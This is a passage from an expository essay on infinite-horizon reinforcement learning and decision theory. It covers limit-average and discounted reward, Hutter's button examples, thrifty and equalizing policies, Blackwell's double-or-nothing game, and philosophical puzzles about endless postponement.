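| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | about 0.677 |
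| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | about 0.669 |

After each run of zeros the average is exactly 1/3, and after each run of ones it is slightly above 2/3. The average never converges because each run is one step longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it always shifts the average by a large amount. If the runs had lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each would make up a smaller and smaller share of the time so far, and the average would tend to 1/2.

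An agent can produce such a sequence in an environment with only two states. In an example from IISc, one state gives a reward of 2 per step and the other gives −2, and the agent can stay or switch. If it spends 1 step in the good state, 3 in the bad one, 9 in the good one, 27 in the bad one and so on, its average reward swings between roughly 1 and −1 forever. The policy causes these swings, since a stationary policy, which always acts the same way in the same state, has a limit average in this environment.

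When the average has no limit, one can use its lower or upper limit instead, both of which always exist for bounded rewards. The lower limit is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, and the upper limit is the highest. For Hutter's sequence they are 1/3 and 2/3. The choice between them affects which policy is best. A reward at every second step has an average of 1/2, so it ranks above Hutter's sequence by the lower limit and below it by the upper limit.

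Enormous delays can also leave the upper limit unchanged. Suppose runs of ones and zeros alternate, and the nth run is n times as long as all the earlier runs combined. The average is at least n/(n + 1) at the end of a run of ones and at most 1/(n + 1) at the end of a run of zeros. The upper limit is therefore 1, the same as for a reward at every step, while the lower limit is 0. The cautious choice is the lower limit for rewards and the upper limit for costs. *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* (Ross, 1967) uses the upper limit for costs and gives conditions under which the choice of limit makes no difference.

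### A delay of any finite length costs nothing

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first n of them add at most n/m to the average over m steps, and n/m tends to 0 as m grows. Hutter calls it an "obvious fact (and problem)" that no finite initial part influences the limit average.

Suppose that pressing a button at step k starts a stream of rewards, 1 at every step from k onwards. The average over the first m steps is then

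$$\frac{m-k+1}{m} \;\to\; 1 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty.$$

An agent that presses at step 1,000 has an average reward of 0.001 at that step and about 0.999 after a million steps. Its limit average is 1, the same as for an agent that presses at step one billion. An agent that never presses has a limit average of 0. The optimal value is therefore 1, and pressing at any step attains it.

An agent that chooses one step at a time can still fail. Until it presses the button, pressing and waiting both leave an average of 1 achievable, so they are tied at every step. If the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it never presses and gets 0. Breaking ties in favour of pressing would prevent this, but the limit average gives the agent no reason to do so. With the button that gives a reward only once, no way of breaking ties would have helped.

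Planning over a growing horizon works well for this button. Over m steps, pressing at step k gives a total reward of m − k + 1, which is highest at k = 1 for every m, so the limit policy presses immediately. But comparing whole policies by their limit averages guarantees only that the agent presses eventually, perhaps as late as step one billion.

A single reward has a limit average of 0 no matter when it arrives, so with Hutter's original button every policy is optimal, including never pressing. The limit average thus avoids the problem that every policy is worse than some other policy, but only because it gives the reward no value. Any finite number of rewards also has a limit average of 0, as do some infinite sequences. For example, a reward of 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on gives about √m rewards in the first m steps, so the average is about 1/√m and tends to 0, although the total is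 infinite.

Sennott's *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* describes the average as a measure of reward far into the future, "neglecting short-term behavior". That may be acceptable for a queue that serves customers for years, but it is a poor fit for an agent with one task to finish. Some stricter criteria break ties between equal averages.

### Streams that improve with waiting

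Suppose that pressing at step k starts a fixed stream of reward, (k − 1)/k per step, that the agent cannot change afterwards. The limit average is then (k − 1)/k, the same value as for Hutter's original button, so the optimal value is 1 and no policy attains it. Waiting is again the only action that preserves value, so an agent that preserves value at every step never presses. IISc has an equivalent example, a chain of states in which the agent can either move on without reward or enter a side state that gives a reward of 1 − 1/i per step forever, where i is the agent's position in the chain.

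Under total reward, pressing at any step from the second onwards would be optimal, because each resulting reward stream has an infinite sum. The limit average correctly ranks a stream of 0.99 above a stream of 0.5, but this ranking leaves the agent without a best policy.

For a finite horizon m, the total reward from pressing at step k is

$$(m-k+1)\,\frac{k-1}{k} \;=\; m + 2 - k - \frac{m+1}{k}.$$

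Over a lifetime of m steps, the total reward is highest when the agent presses at step k, where k is about √(m + 1). With 99 steps, the agent should press at step 10 and collect 0.9 for 90 steps, a total of 81. With 9,999 steps, it should press at step 100 and collect 0.99 for 9,900 steps, a total of 9,801. The best wait is about 9 percent of the shorter lifetime and 1 percent of the longer one, but the number of steps in the wait still grows without bound as m increases, so the limit policy never presses.

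### Growing blocks of work

The work-and-holiday environment does have a policy that attains the best average. An agent that repeats n days of work and n² days of rest forever has a limit average of

$$\frac{n^2}{n + n^2} = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 1/2 for n = 1, 10/11 for n = 10 and always below 1. No fixed cycle reaches 1, because some fixed share of the days always goes to work. But the agent can lengthen its blocks as it goes, with one day of work and one of rest, then two of work and four of rest, then three and nine. After N blocks, the share of days with a reward is

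$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + N^2}{(1 + \cdots + N) + (1^2 + \cdots + N^2)} = \frac{2N+1}{2N+4}.$$

The average is 0.875 after 10 blocks and about 0.985 after 100. Each new stretch of work lowers it only slightly, and by less each time. For example, the eleven workdays after the tenth block lower it from 0.875 to about 0.854. The limit average therefore exists and equals 1, the highest possible value.

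Longer blocks do not always improve the average. Suppose each stretch of work is as long as the holiday before it, so the agent works 2 days, rests 4, works 4, rests 16, works 16, rests 256 and so on. The average is close to 1 at the end of each holiday, but falls to about 1/2 by the end of the following stretch of work. This policy is as good as the one with slowly growing blocks when measured by the upper limit, which is 1, but its lower limit is only 1/2.

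Averaging does not rule out endless work. After any number of workdays, the agent can still start the growing blocks and reach an average of 1, because the days already spent don't affect the limit. Work is therefore value-preserving every day, but an agent that always works gets an average of 0. Rest is also value-preserving, even when it brings no reward, so work and rest are again tied. Planning over longer and longer horizons still leads to a policy of endless work, as it did without averaging.

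### Environments with finitely many states

Averages behave best in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where some stationary policy without random choices attains the optimal average (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020, *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*). There are only finitely many such policies and each has a limit average, so one of them must have the highest. Policies that use memory or chance cannot do better. According to Sennott, some stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and this policy also attains the optimal average.

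The work-and-holiday environment is not in this class because it has to keep track of unlimited numbers of days worked and days of holiday left. The button that starts a stream of 1s is, since it needs only two states, "not yet pressed" and "pressed". A stationary policy either presses the button at once or never does, and pressing at once is optimal. But an agent that takes value-preserving actions and breaks ties towards waiting never presses the button and gets 0. So even when finitely many states ensure that a best policy exists, an agent choosing one step at a time may still fail to find it.

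An agent that doesn't know its environment can also do well on average under suitable conditions. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considers an agent that, like AIXI, maximizes expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments, but with any countable class of environments in the mixture. Let $w_\nu$ be the weight of environment ν. Let $V^*_\nu$, $V^\xi_\nu$ and $V^p_\nu$ be the average rewards over a lifetime of m steps for the informed agent, the mixture agent and any other policy p. If μ is the true environment, then

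$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu - V^\xi_\mu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^\xi_\nu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^p_\nu).$$

The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative. The second holds because the mixture agent has the highest weighted sum of values. For example, if p loses at most 0.00001 per step in every environment and the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture agent loses at most 0.01 per step. If we can choose a policy for each m so that the loss in every environment tends to 0 as m grows, the mixture agent's loss also tends to 0.

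Hutter shows that such policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. His proof sketch uses an agent that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. The random phase takes up a share $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime, and the estimation error reduces the reward per step by a similar amount. With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent would experiment for about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent. The limit average is insensitive to finite delays, which makes it risky but helps this agent, because the reward lost while learning disappears from the average.

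The result does not extend to the class of all computable environments, which AIXI uses, because no policy can do well in both of Hutter's environments with swapped first actions. The environment with a button that starts a stream of 1s is not ergodic either, since the agent can never return to the unpressed state after pressing the button.

More importantly for postponement, the result concerns a different policy for each lifetime m, which Hutter calls its "unattractive point". If the class contains only the work-and-holiday environment, the mixture agent is the same as the informed agent, and for every m it achieves exactly the highest possible average. Hutter's result holds, but as m grows, these policies converge to working forever. To get a single policy, Hutter uses discounted reward instead.

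### Environments with infinitely many states

Xia and colleagues discuss an example from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. The example has states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i, the agent can stay and receive 1 − 1/i, or advance to state i + 1 and receive nothing. A stationary policy without random choices either stays forever in some state i and averages 1 − 1/i, or always advances and averages 0, so no such policy reaches an average of 1.

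A policy with memory can reach an average of 1. It stays i times in state i and then advances, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on. When it leaves state n, it has collected a total reward of n(n − 1)/2 in n(n + 3)/2 steps, an average of (n − 1)/(n + 3). This is about 0.69 for n = 10 and 0.96 for n = 100. As with the growing blocks of work, the agent can keep improving its prospects while it spends almost all its time collecting rewards, because staying in a state, unlike pressing the button, doesn't commit it forever.

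Xia and colleagues attribute the lack of an optimal stationary policy to a discontinuity in the average reward. Policies that advance through the first k states and then stay in a later one have averages close to 1 when k is large, but the policy that always advances has an average of 0. In their reversed version of the example, staying in state i costs 1/i, advancing costs nothing, and the agent minimizes its average cost. The average is then continuous, and always advancing is optimal, with an average cost of 0. Both versions have infinitely many states, so having infinitely many states does not by itself rule out an optimal stationary policy.

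In another example, from IISc, no stationary policy even gets close to the best average. The agent climbs a chain of states without reward and can gamble in any state i. With probability $\alpha_i$ the gamble succeeds, and the agent receives 2 per step on its way back to state 1. Otherwise it never receives any reward again. A stationary policy that keeps gambling in the same states faces the same risks each time, so it eventually loses and has an average of 0. A better policy climbs further before each new gamble, because the risk is smaller higher up. With $\alpha_i = 1 - 1/(4i^2)$, an agent that gambles once in each state, in order, has a probability of 2/π, or about 0.64, of never losing. Its climbs and rewarded returns take equally long, so it averages 1 per step if it never loses, and its expected average is also about 0.64.

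This agent could do even better by delaying its first gamble. If it starts gambling at state 10, its chance of never losing is the product of $\alpha_{10}$, $\alpha_{11}$ and so on, about 0.97. It can bring this chance arbitrarily close to 1 by starting later, but if it never starts, it gets nothing.

*Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) studies agents that maximize the probability that the lower limit of their average reward is at least 0. To act near-optimally in a Markov decision process with countably many states, such an agent needs to remember only the number of steps and the total reward so far, besides knowing its current state.

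Ross shows that discounting can lead to the worst possible average, even when the discount factor is very close to 1. In his example, the agent pays a cost of 1 at each step on a main road. It can turn off after n steps, in which case it pays nothing for the next n steps and 2 at every step from then on. Staying on the road forever has an average cost of 1, and turning off at any point has an average cost of 2. With a discount factor γ, turning off after n steps has a total discounted cost of

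$$\frac{1 - \gamma^n + 2\gamma^{2n}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

for staying. Turning off is therefore better whenever $\gamma^n < 1/2$, which always happens for large enough n. With γ = 0.99, it pays from n = 69 onwards, and the best choice is n = 138. With γ = 0.999, the best choice is about 1,386. However patient the discounted agent is, it eventually turns off and then pays 2 per step forever. The limit of these policies as γ approaches 1 is to stay on the road, which is optimal. With the button, the plans for finite horizons are good and their limit is bad. In Ross's example, the discounted plans are bad and their limit is good.

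The best turning point in Ross's example changes with γ. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example in which one policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1 but does not have the optimal average. Sennott's result shows that this cannot happen in finite Markov decision processes.

Ross also gives a condition that guarantees a stationary optimal policy even with infinitely many states. Every action in every state must have a probability of at least some fixed α > 0 of leading to the same particular state at the next step. Maximizing the average is then equivalent to maximizing discounted reward in a modified environment with a discount factor of 1 − α. If the agent has at least a 1 percent chance of starting over in that state at each step, the discount factor is 0.99. Any advantage it gains by waiting is unlikely to last much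 longer than 100 steps, so delaying forever no longer looks attractive.

### Late discounted reward

Averages and discounted rewards are nevertheless closely related far into the future. Let the discount weights $\gamma_k$ be positive, never increase and have a finite sum. The discounted value from step k onwards, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, is

$$V_k = \frac{\gamma_k r_k + \gamma_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \cdots}{\gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \cdots}.$$

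Hutter proves that if $V_k$ has a limit as $k$ grows and the limit average also exists, then the two limits are equal. This is true for every bounded sequence of rewards, no matter what environment produces it.

Either limit can exist without the other. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has an average of 1/2, but with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, $V_k$ alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. The sequence with runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has no limit average, but with weights proportional to $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, $V_k$ tends to 1/2. Which limits exist depends on how far ahead the weight is spread. With geometric discounting, half the remaining weight always falls on the same number of upcoming steps, so every short run changes $V_k$. With the slower weights, that number grows faster than k, so $V_k$ averages over more and more runs. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, half the remaining weight falls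 on the next k steps, and either both limits exist or neither does.

The theorem compares two measures of a sequence of rewards that a policy has already produced, so it does not help an agent choose a good policy. The two measures agree even for endless work, the worst possible behaviour. Endless work produces only zeros, so its limit average and its late discounted value are both 0.

Like the average, late discounted value ignores any finite delay. If pressing a button starts a stream of 1s, $V_k$ tends to 1 as k grows, whether the agent presses at step 10 or at step one billion. Discounting from the first step would favour the earlier press, but letting k grow removes that preference. If a press at step n instead gives a reward of (n − 1)/n at every later step, the late value is also (n − 1)/n, so again no policy attains the optimal value of 1.

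An agent that maximizes discounted reward from the first step may not achieve a good late value either. In Ross's example, the discounted agent turns off the road and incurs a cost of 2 at every step from some point on. Its average cost and late discounted cost are both 2, as Hutter's theorem requires, but it could have kept both at 1 by staying on the road.

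## Keeping value versus collecting it

An agent that waits forever in front of Hutter's button never takes an action that lowers the reward it could still get, yet it receives nothing. An optimal policy must both keep value and collect it. In their 1965 book on sequential betting, *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. A thrifty policy takes only actions that preserve value. Under an equalizing policy, the value still to be collected tends to zero.

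Dubins and Savage used a version of probability theory in which the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens need not equal the sum of their probabilities. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated the result in standard probability theory. Other authors extended it to dynamic programming, the general theory behind backward planning. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010) write in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that it holds there "in great generality".

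### Where the missing reward goes

The proof is a kind of bookkeeping. Suppose that rewards are never negative, that the agent doesn't discount them and that the optimal value V* at the start is finite. If the agent follows a policy π for n steps, V* splits into three amounts:

- $R_n$ is the expected reward collected so far.
- $L_n$ is the expected value left, meaning the most that the agent could still expect to receive after step n, averaged over the histories that π may produce.
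- $M_n$ is the expected value lost through mistakes, meaning actions that did not preserve value.

At every step,

$$V^* = R_n + L_n + M_n.$$

At the start, all the value is in $L_0$. Each step turns some of the remaining value into reward and, if the action is a mistake, loses some of it. Lost value never comes back, so $R_n$ and $M_n$ can only rise. Their sum cannot exceed V*, so both converge, and therefore $L_n$ converges too. The limit of $R_n$ is V(π), the value of the policy. Writing M and L for the other two limits, we get

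$$V^* - V(\pi) = M + L.$$

Neither M nor L can be negative, so the policy is optimal exactly when both are zero. A policy is thrifty when M = 0 and equalizing when L = 0. Pressing Hutter's button at step 10 gives M = 0.1 and L = 0. Never pressing it gives M = 0 and L = 1, and is the standard example of a thrifty policy that is not equalizing.

The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give essentially the same proof and describe a thrifty policy as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". The formula also covers near-optimal policies, since π is within ε of optimal exactly when M + L is at most ε. Sudderth also gave conditions for near-optimality, a problem that Dubins and Savage had not considered.

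This argument requires the optimal value to be finite. In the work-and-holiday environment, alternating work and rest forever maximizes total reward, but the remaining value is infinite after every step, so it never tends to zero. Negative rewards are less of an obstacle. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (1975) allows rewards of both signs as long as the expected sum of their absolute values is finite under every policy. The earlier loan example meets this condition because the absolute values of its rewards, 1 and −1, sum to 2.

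Economists use a similar pair of conditions for plans such as how much to save each year. An Euler equation holds when shifting a little consumption between neighbouring periods would not improve the plan. A transversality condition, in its usual form, requires the value of the remaining savings to tend to zero. Karatzas and Sudderth study how these two conditions relate to thrifty and equalizing plans.

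### Double or nothing

With Hutter's button, the agent can always press later, but in an example the statistician David Blackwell published in 1967, a thrifty agent permanently loses its opportunity. Peerzada (2024) describes the example in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a commentary on Blackwell's paper.

The agent stands at position n, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can leave the game and collect $2^n - 1$ in total, at 1 per step. Or it can gamble, with an equal chance of moving up to position n + 1 or of ending with nothing. If it plans to gamble k times and then leave, its expected reward is

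$$\frac{1}{2^k}\,\bigl(2^{n+k} - 1\bigr) = 2^n - \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

The optimal value at position n is therefore $2^n$, and no policy reaches it. Gambling preserves this value, because it gives a 1/2 chance of reaching a position worth twice as much. Leaving always gives up exactly 1 unit of this value, so a thrifty agent must gamble at every position, and it loses everything with probability 1.

The value left stays the same on average. An agent that starts at position 1 has about one chance in a million of surviving 20 gambles, but position 21 is worth about two million, so the expected value left is still 2. In almost every run, the value left drops to zero after a few gambles. The policy still fails the equalizing condition, because that condition concerns the expected value, which never falls.

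### Why Bellman's equation is not enough

Named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, Bellman's equation requires the value now to equal the best available sum of immediate reward and value at the next step:

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h a e)\,\bigr].$$

For a finite horizon, the equation determines every value, because the value after the last step is zero. An infinite future has no last step, and wrong values can satisfy the equation too. In Blackwell's game it becomes

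$$V(n) = \max\bigl\{\,2^n - 1,\; \tfrac12 V(n+1)\,\bigr\}.$$

The true values $2^n$ satisfy this, but so do $3 \cdot 2^n$ and $100 \cdot 2^n$. With the inflated values, each position seems worth a lot because the next one does, and the values never have to match any actual reward.

According to Peerzada, Blackwell proved that when rewards are nonnegative and the set of actions is countable, the optimal value is the smallest nonnegative solution of the equation. You can find it by starting with a value of 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly, which amounts to planning over horizons of 1, 2, 3 steps and so on. This is why the finite-horizon values for the button and the holidays approached the optimal value, even though the policies went wrong.

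Discounting removes the false solutions. Let D be the least upper bound on the difference between two bounded solutions across all histories. With a discount factor γ < 1, a difference of at most D at the next step changes the value now by at most γD. So D ≤ γD, which means D = 0 and the two solutions are the same. Without discounting, the same argument gives only D ≤ D, which is true for any D.

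Knowing the true values does not guarantee a good policy. An agent that knows the true values in Blackwell's game and always takes the action with the highest sum will gamble until it loses. Using the equation to check each action for mistakes can show that M = 0, but L may still be positive.

In some problems, L is zero for every policy. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) considers systems that should reach a target before leaving a safe region, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision. Its existence theorem assumes that the system always does one or the other in finite time. An aircraft that could circle safely forever would violate this assumption. Circling would not reduce its chance of landing later, so the aircraft could be thrifty without ever landing.

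When rewards are nonnegative, a safer test uses the policy's own value instead of the optimal value. Blackwell's paper contains the theorem behind it. Suppose that a nonnegative function u satisfies

$$u(h) \;\ge\; \sum_e \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + u(h a e)\,\bigr]$$

for every history and action. Applying the inequality n times shows that u at the start is at least the reward any policy expects in n steps plus the expected value of u afterwards. Since u is never negative, u is at least the expected reward in n steps, for every n, and so no policy has a value above u. If a policy's own values satisfy Bellman's equation at every history, they can serve as u, and the policy is optimal.

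The policy of always gambling fails this test because its value is 0 at every position, while leaving from position 3 gives 7. Likewise, an agent that intends to wait forever could find the fault in its plan by comparing what the plan will yield with what a single press of the button would yield.

### When every reward is a cost

If rewards are never positive, the situation reverses and a thrifty policy is always optimal. Strauch (1966) studied this case in *Negative dynamic programming*. A thrifty policy has M = 0, so $V^* = R_n + L_n$ at every step. The value left, $L_n$, cannot be positive, so $R_n$ is never below $V^*$, and neither is the policy's total reward.

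An agent that faces only costs may therefore be right to postpone forever. Suppose it owes a bill of 1 and can put off paying each day at no charge. Never paying costs nothing, so it is the best policy. The test based on a policy's own value gives the wrong answer here. Always paying at once has a value of −1, which satisfies Bellman's equation because postponing for one day and then paying also costs 1. The equation compares paying today only with paying tomorrow, not with never paying.

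| | Rewards never negative, no discounting | Rewards never positive, no discounting | Bounded rewards, geometric discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every thrifty policy optimal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a policy optimal if its own value satisfies Bellman's equation? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which solution of Bellman's equation is the optimal value? | The smallest nonnegative one | The largest one that is never positive | The only bounded one |

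With infinitely many actions, negative rewards can also make the finite-horizon values misleading. Suppose the agent must choose a whole number n and then receives a reward of −1 after n steps. For any finite horizon, it can choose n large enough to put the −1 beyond that horizon. The optimal value is therefore 0 for every finite horizon but −1 for the infinite future, because the −1 arrives eventually whatever the agent chooses. Applying Bellman's equation once more to the limits of the finite-horizon values gives the correct −1, because the limiting value after any choice of n is −1. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* proves that continuing the calculation past infinity in this way, called transfinite iteration, always leads to the optimal value. With finitely many actions, the ordinary limit is already correct.

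A designer can't prevent postponement by subtracting 1 from every reward so that none is positive. *On the Computability of AIXI* points out that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal for a discounted agent, provided that the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Without discounting, however, subtracting 1 gives every policy for Hutter's button a total of minus infinity, so every policy is optimal, including never pressing.

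### Policies that look only at the current state

Much of the classical work asked whether an agent needs to remember its past or can do as well with a stationary policy. In Blackwell's game, every stationary policy falls at least 1 short of optimal from some starting position, because it either gambles at every position and gets 0, or leaves from some position and gets 1 less than optimal there. A policy that remembers where it started can do better. For example, if it gambles ten times and then leaves, it falls short by less than 0.001.

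The stationary policies look better if we measure their shortfall as a share of the optimal value. Suppose the agent gambles at positions 1 to 9 and leaves from position 10 onwards. From position 10 it gets 1,023 out of an optimal value of 1,024, and it loses no larger a share from any other position. According to Peerzada, *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* (Ornstein, 1969) proved that if rewards are nonnegative, the states are countable and the optimal value is finite everywhere, then for any ε > 0 some stationary policy achieves at least a share 1 − ε of the optimal value from every state. Blackwell had proved a weaker result that also covers uncountable sets of states. For any fixed probability distribution over starting states, if the best achievable average value is finite, a stationary policy can come within ε of it.

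Ornstein's theorem does not extend to all uncountable sets of states. He constructed a problem in which the agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from every state, but every stationary policy has some starting state from which it succeeds with probability below one half. However, Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, showed that if the starting state is drawn from a given distribution, then for any share below 1, some stationary policy achieves that share of the optimal value with probability 1.

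None of these theorems guarantees that an optimal policy exists. But Blackwell and Ornstein proved that, for nonnegative rewards and countably many states, if any policy is optimal, some stationary policy is too. Hordijk extended this to rewards that can be positive or negative, under his condition on total size, and proved that an optimal stationary policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and finitely many actions in each.

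Finitely many states are not enough by themselves. In Hordijk's counterexample, the agent starts in a state that pays nothing and chooses two probabilities, a and b. With probability a it moves to a state that pays 1, with probability b it moves to a state that pays 2, and otherwise it stays and chooses again. The game ends after a payment. The agent may choose any a and b that add up to at most 1, provided that b is no larger than √a. If it always makes the same choice, its expected reward is

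$$\frac{a + 2b}{a + b}.$$

With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, the agent's expected total reward is about 1.990, and it takes about 99 steps on average to leave the first state. With a = 0.000001 and b = 0.001, the expected reward is about 1.999, but the average rises to about 999 steps. The optimal value is 2, and the agent approaches it by accepting longer delays. In the limit where a = b = 0, the agent stays forever and receives nothing. Staying is the only action that preserves value, because any other action loses an amount a.

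This can happen only if waiting has an immediate reward of zero. Hordijk proves that a problem with finitely many states has an optimal stationary policy if no action ever has an immediate reward of exactly zero and the actions and rewards meet certain technical conditions. He also requires the total size of the rewards to be finite, so an agent in such a problem cannot stay in one state forever and keep adding the same nonzero amount.

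### Why discounting guarantees a best policy

In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014), Lattimore and Hutter republished their theorem that discounting guarantees that an optimal policy exists. The proof assumes finitely many actions and percepts (observation-reward pairs), rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. It starts with a sequence of better and better policies and constructs a policy that they converge to.

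There are only finitely many histories of each length, so we can put all histories in a single list. Given any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many must choose the same action at the first history, because there are finitely many actions. We keep only those. Infinitely many of these must agree at the second history, so we again keep only those, and continue down the list. We then choose one policy that survived the first round, one later in the sequence that survived the second, and so on. At each history, the chosen policies all take the same action from some point on. These actions define a policy, which is the limit of the chosen policies. Every infinite sequence of policies therefore has a convergent subsequence, which makes the set of policies compact.

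Next, consider two policies that agree at every history up to step T. They have the same expected reward for the first T steps, so their values can differ only because of later rewards. Since no reward exceeds 1, the difference is at most

$$\gamma_{T+1} + \gamma_{T+2} + \gamma_{T+3} + \cdots$$

The sum of all the weights is finite, so this remainder tends to 0 as T grows. Policies that agree for long enough therefore have almost equal values, so value is continuous in the policy.

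Therefore, if the values of a sequence of policies rise to the optimal value, some subsequence converges to a policy that achieves that value. This was not true for the undiscounted button.

The theorem about thrifty and equalizing policies gives a shorter proof. With finitely many actions, after every history at least one action preserves value, so a thrifty policy exists. The value left after step T is at most the remainder above, so every policy is equalizing. The thrifty policy is therefore optimal after every history.

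Without discounting, the set of policies is still compact, because compactness depends only on the number of actions and histories, but the continuity step fails. If every weight is 1, the weights after step T add up to infinity however large T is, so their sum no longer limits the difference between two policies' values.

The sign of the rewards decides in which direction value can jump. Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy π in the first m steps. This amount is always continuous, since it depends on finitely many histories. If policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ converge to π and rewards are never negative, then

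$$V_m(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} V_m(\pi_n) \le \liminf_{n \to \infty} V(\pi_n),$$

where lim inf stands for the lower limit. This is true for every m, so the value of the limit policy is at most the lower limit of the values of the policies approaching it. It can be lower, as with the button, but never higher. If rewards are never positive, the inequality reverses and the limit policy is at least as good as the upper limit of their values. An optimal policy then exists even without discounting, provided that there are finitely many actions and percepts.

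### Histories that never repeat

Hordijk's theorem for finitely many states and actions does not apply to an agent such as AIXI. Its environment may depend on the whole past, so each history has to count as a separate state. Every step makes the history longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the number of states is infinite. A policy that assigns an action to each history is automatically stationary, and there are infinitely many such policies, so there may be no best one.

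According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, if the next state depends on at most the last k states, one can convert the model into a larger one in which only the current state matters. For an environment with two actions and four percepts that depends on the last ten steps, the larger model has $8^{10}$ states, or about a billion, so the theorems for finite models still apply. No such k exists for the class of all computable environments or for the work-and-holiday environment.

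AIXI needs infinitely many states even when the true environment has only one. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that AIXI doesn't know. AIXI's expected reward from the next pull depends on how often the lever has given a reward so far, and the number of possible records grows with every pull.

Ornstein's theorem still applies to an informed agent with finitely many actions and percepts, because the set of finite histories is countable. If rewards are nonnegative and the optimal value is finite after every history, some policy achieves at least 99 percent of the optimal value after every history. For the version of Hutter's button with only two possible rewards, one such policy is to press at step 100, or immediately if the button is still unpressed after that.

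If AIXI maximizes undiscounted total reward, every policy has infinite expected value. AIXI's mixture always includes a program that fits the history so far and gives a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever the agent does. This program has positive weight, however small, which is enough to make the expected total infinite. AIXI therefore cannot use total reward to choose between actions.

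## Choosing when every option is beaten by another

Proving that Hutter's button has no best policy doesn't tell an agent what to do. John Pollock's "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?" (*Noûs*, 1983) raises the same difficulty in a puzzle about wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, whereas a fine wine normally improves for some years and then goes bad. Pollock asks when we should drink it. If the drinker is immortal and perfectly patient, drinking it on any day is worse than waiting until the next, but never drinking it wastes the bottle.

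Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, poses a moral version of the problem. An altruist who wants to do as much good as possible sets up a trust and has to decide when it should end and give its money away. Landesman argues that whatever date the altruist picks, a later one would do more good, because interest compounds and people go on needing help. At 5 percent a year above inflation, for example, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 after 100 years and $138,000 after 101. But if the altruist keeps postponing the date forever, the trust never helps anyone.

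### From one more day to never

An agent that thinks about one day at a time seems to have an argument for leaving the bottle closed:

1. On any day, waiting and drinking the wine tomorrow is better than drinking it today.
2. A rational agent should do whichever of the two is better.
3. So on every day it should wait.
4. So it should never drink the wine.

Premise 1 follows from the description of the wine, and premise 2 is the ordinary idea of maximizing. However, the better option in premise 1 is to wait today and drink tomorrow, and line 3 includes only the waiting. Waiting is better than drinking today only if the agent does drink on some later day. An agent that accepts the argument never will drink, because it will reason the same way every day. For that agent, the alternative to drinking today is never drinking, which is worse.

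Line 4 infers a claim about the whole plan from a claim about each day. Premise 1 compares only plans that end with drinking the wine, and implies that each of them is worse than the next. Never drinking is worse than all of them. So if a rational agent must always prefer the better plan, that requirement counts against never drinking as much as against drinking on any particular day.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) find a similar mistake in a puzzle they call "Trumped". Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. When that day ends, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Trump accepts every offer and spends eternity in Hell. Each offer would be good on its own, but he never considers which later offers he will accept. In Hutter's holiday example, too,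 each further day of work was worthwhile only if the agent would eventually rest.

### When no option is permissible

One reply is that the agent can't choose rightly. If an option is permissible only when no available option is better, then it is impermissible to drink the wine on any given day, and also impermissible never to drink it. Landesman calls the altruist's position a dilemma. This reply keeps the maximizing rule unchanged and doesn't treat any date as special.

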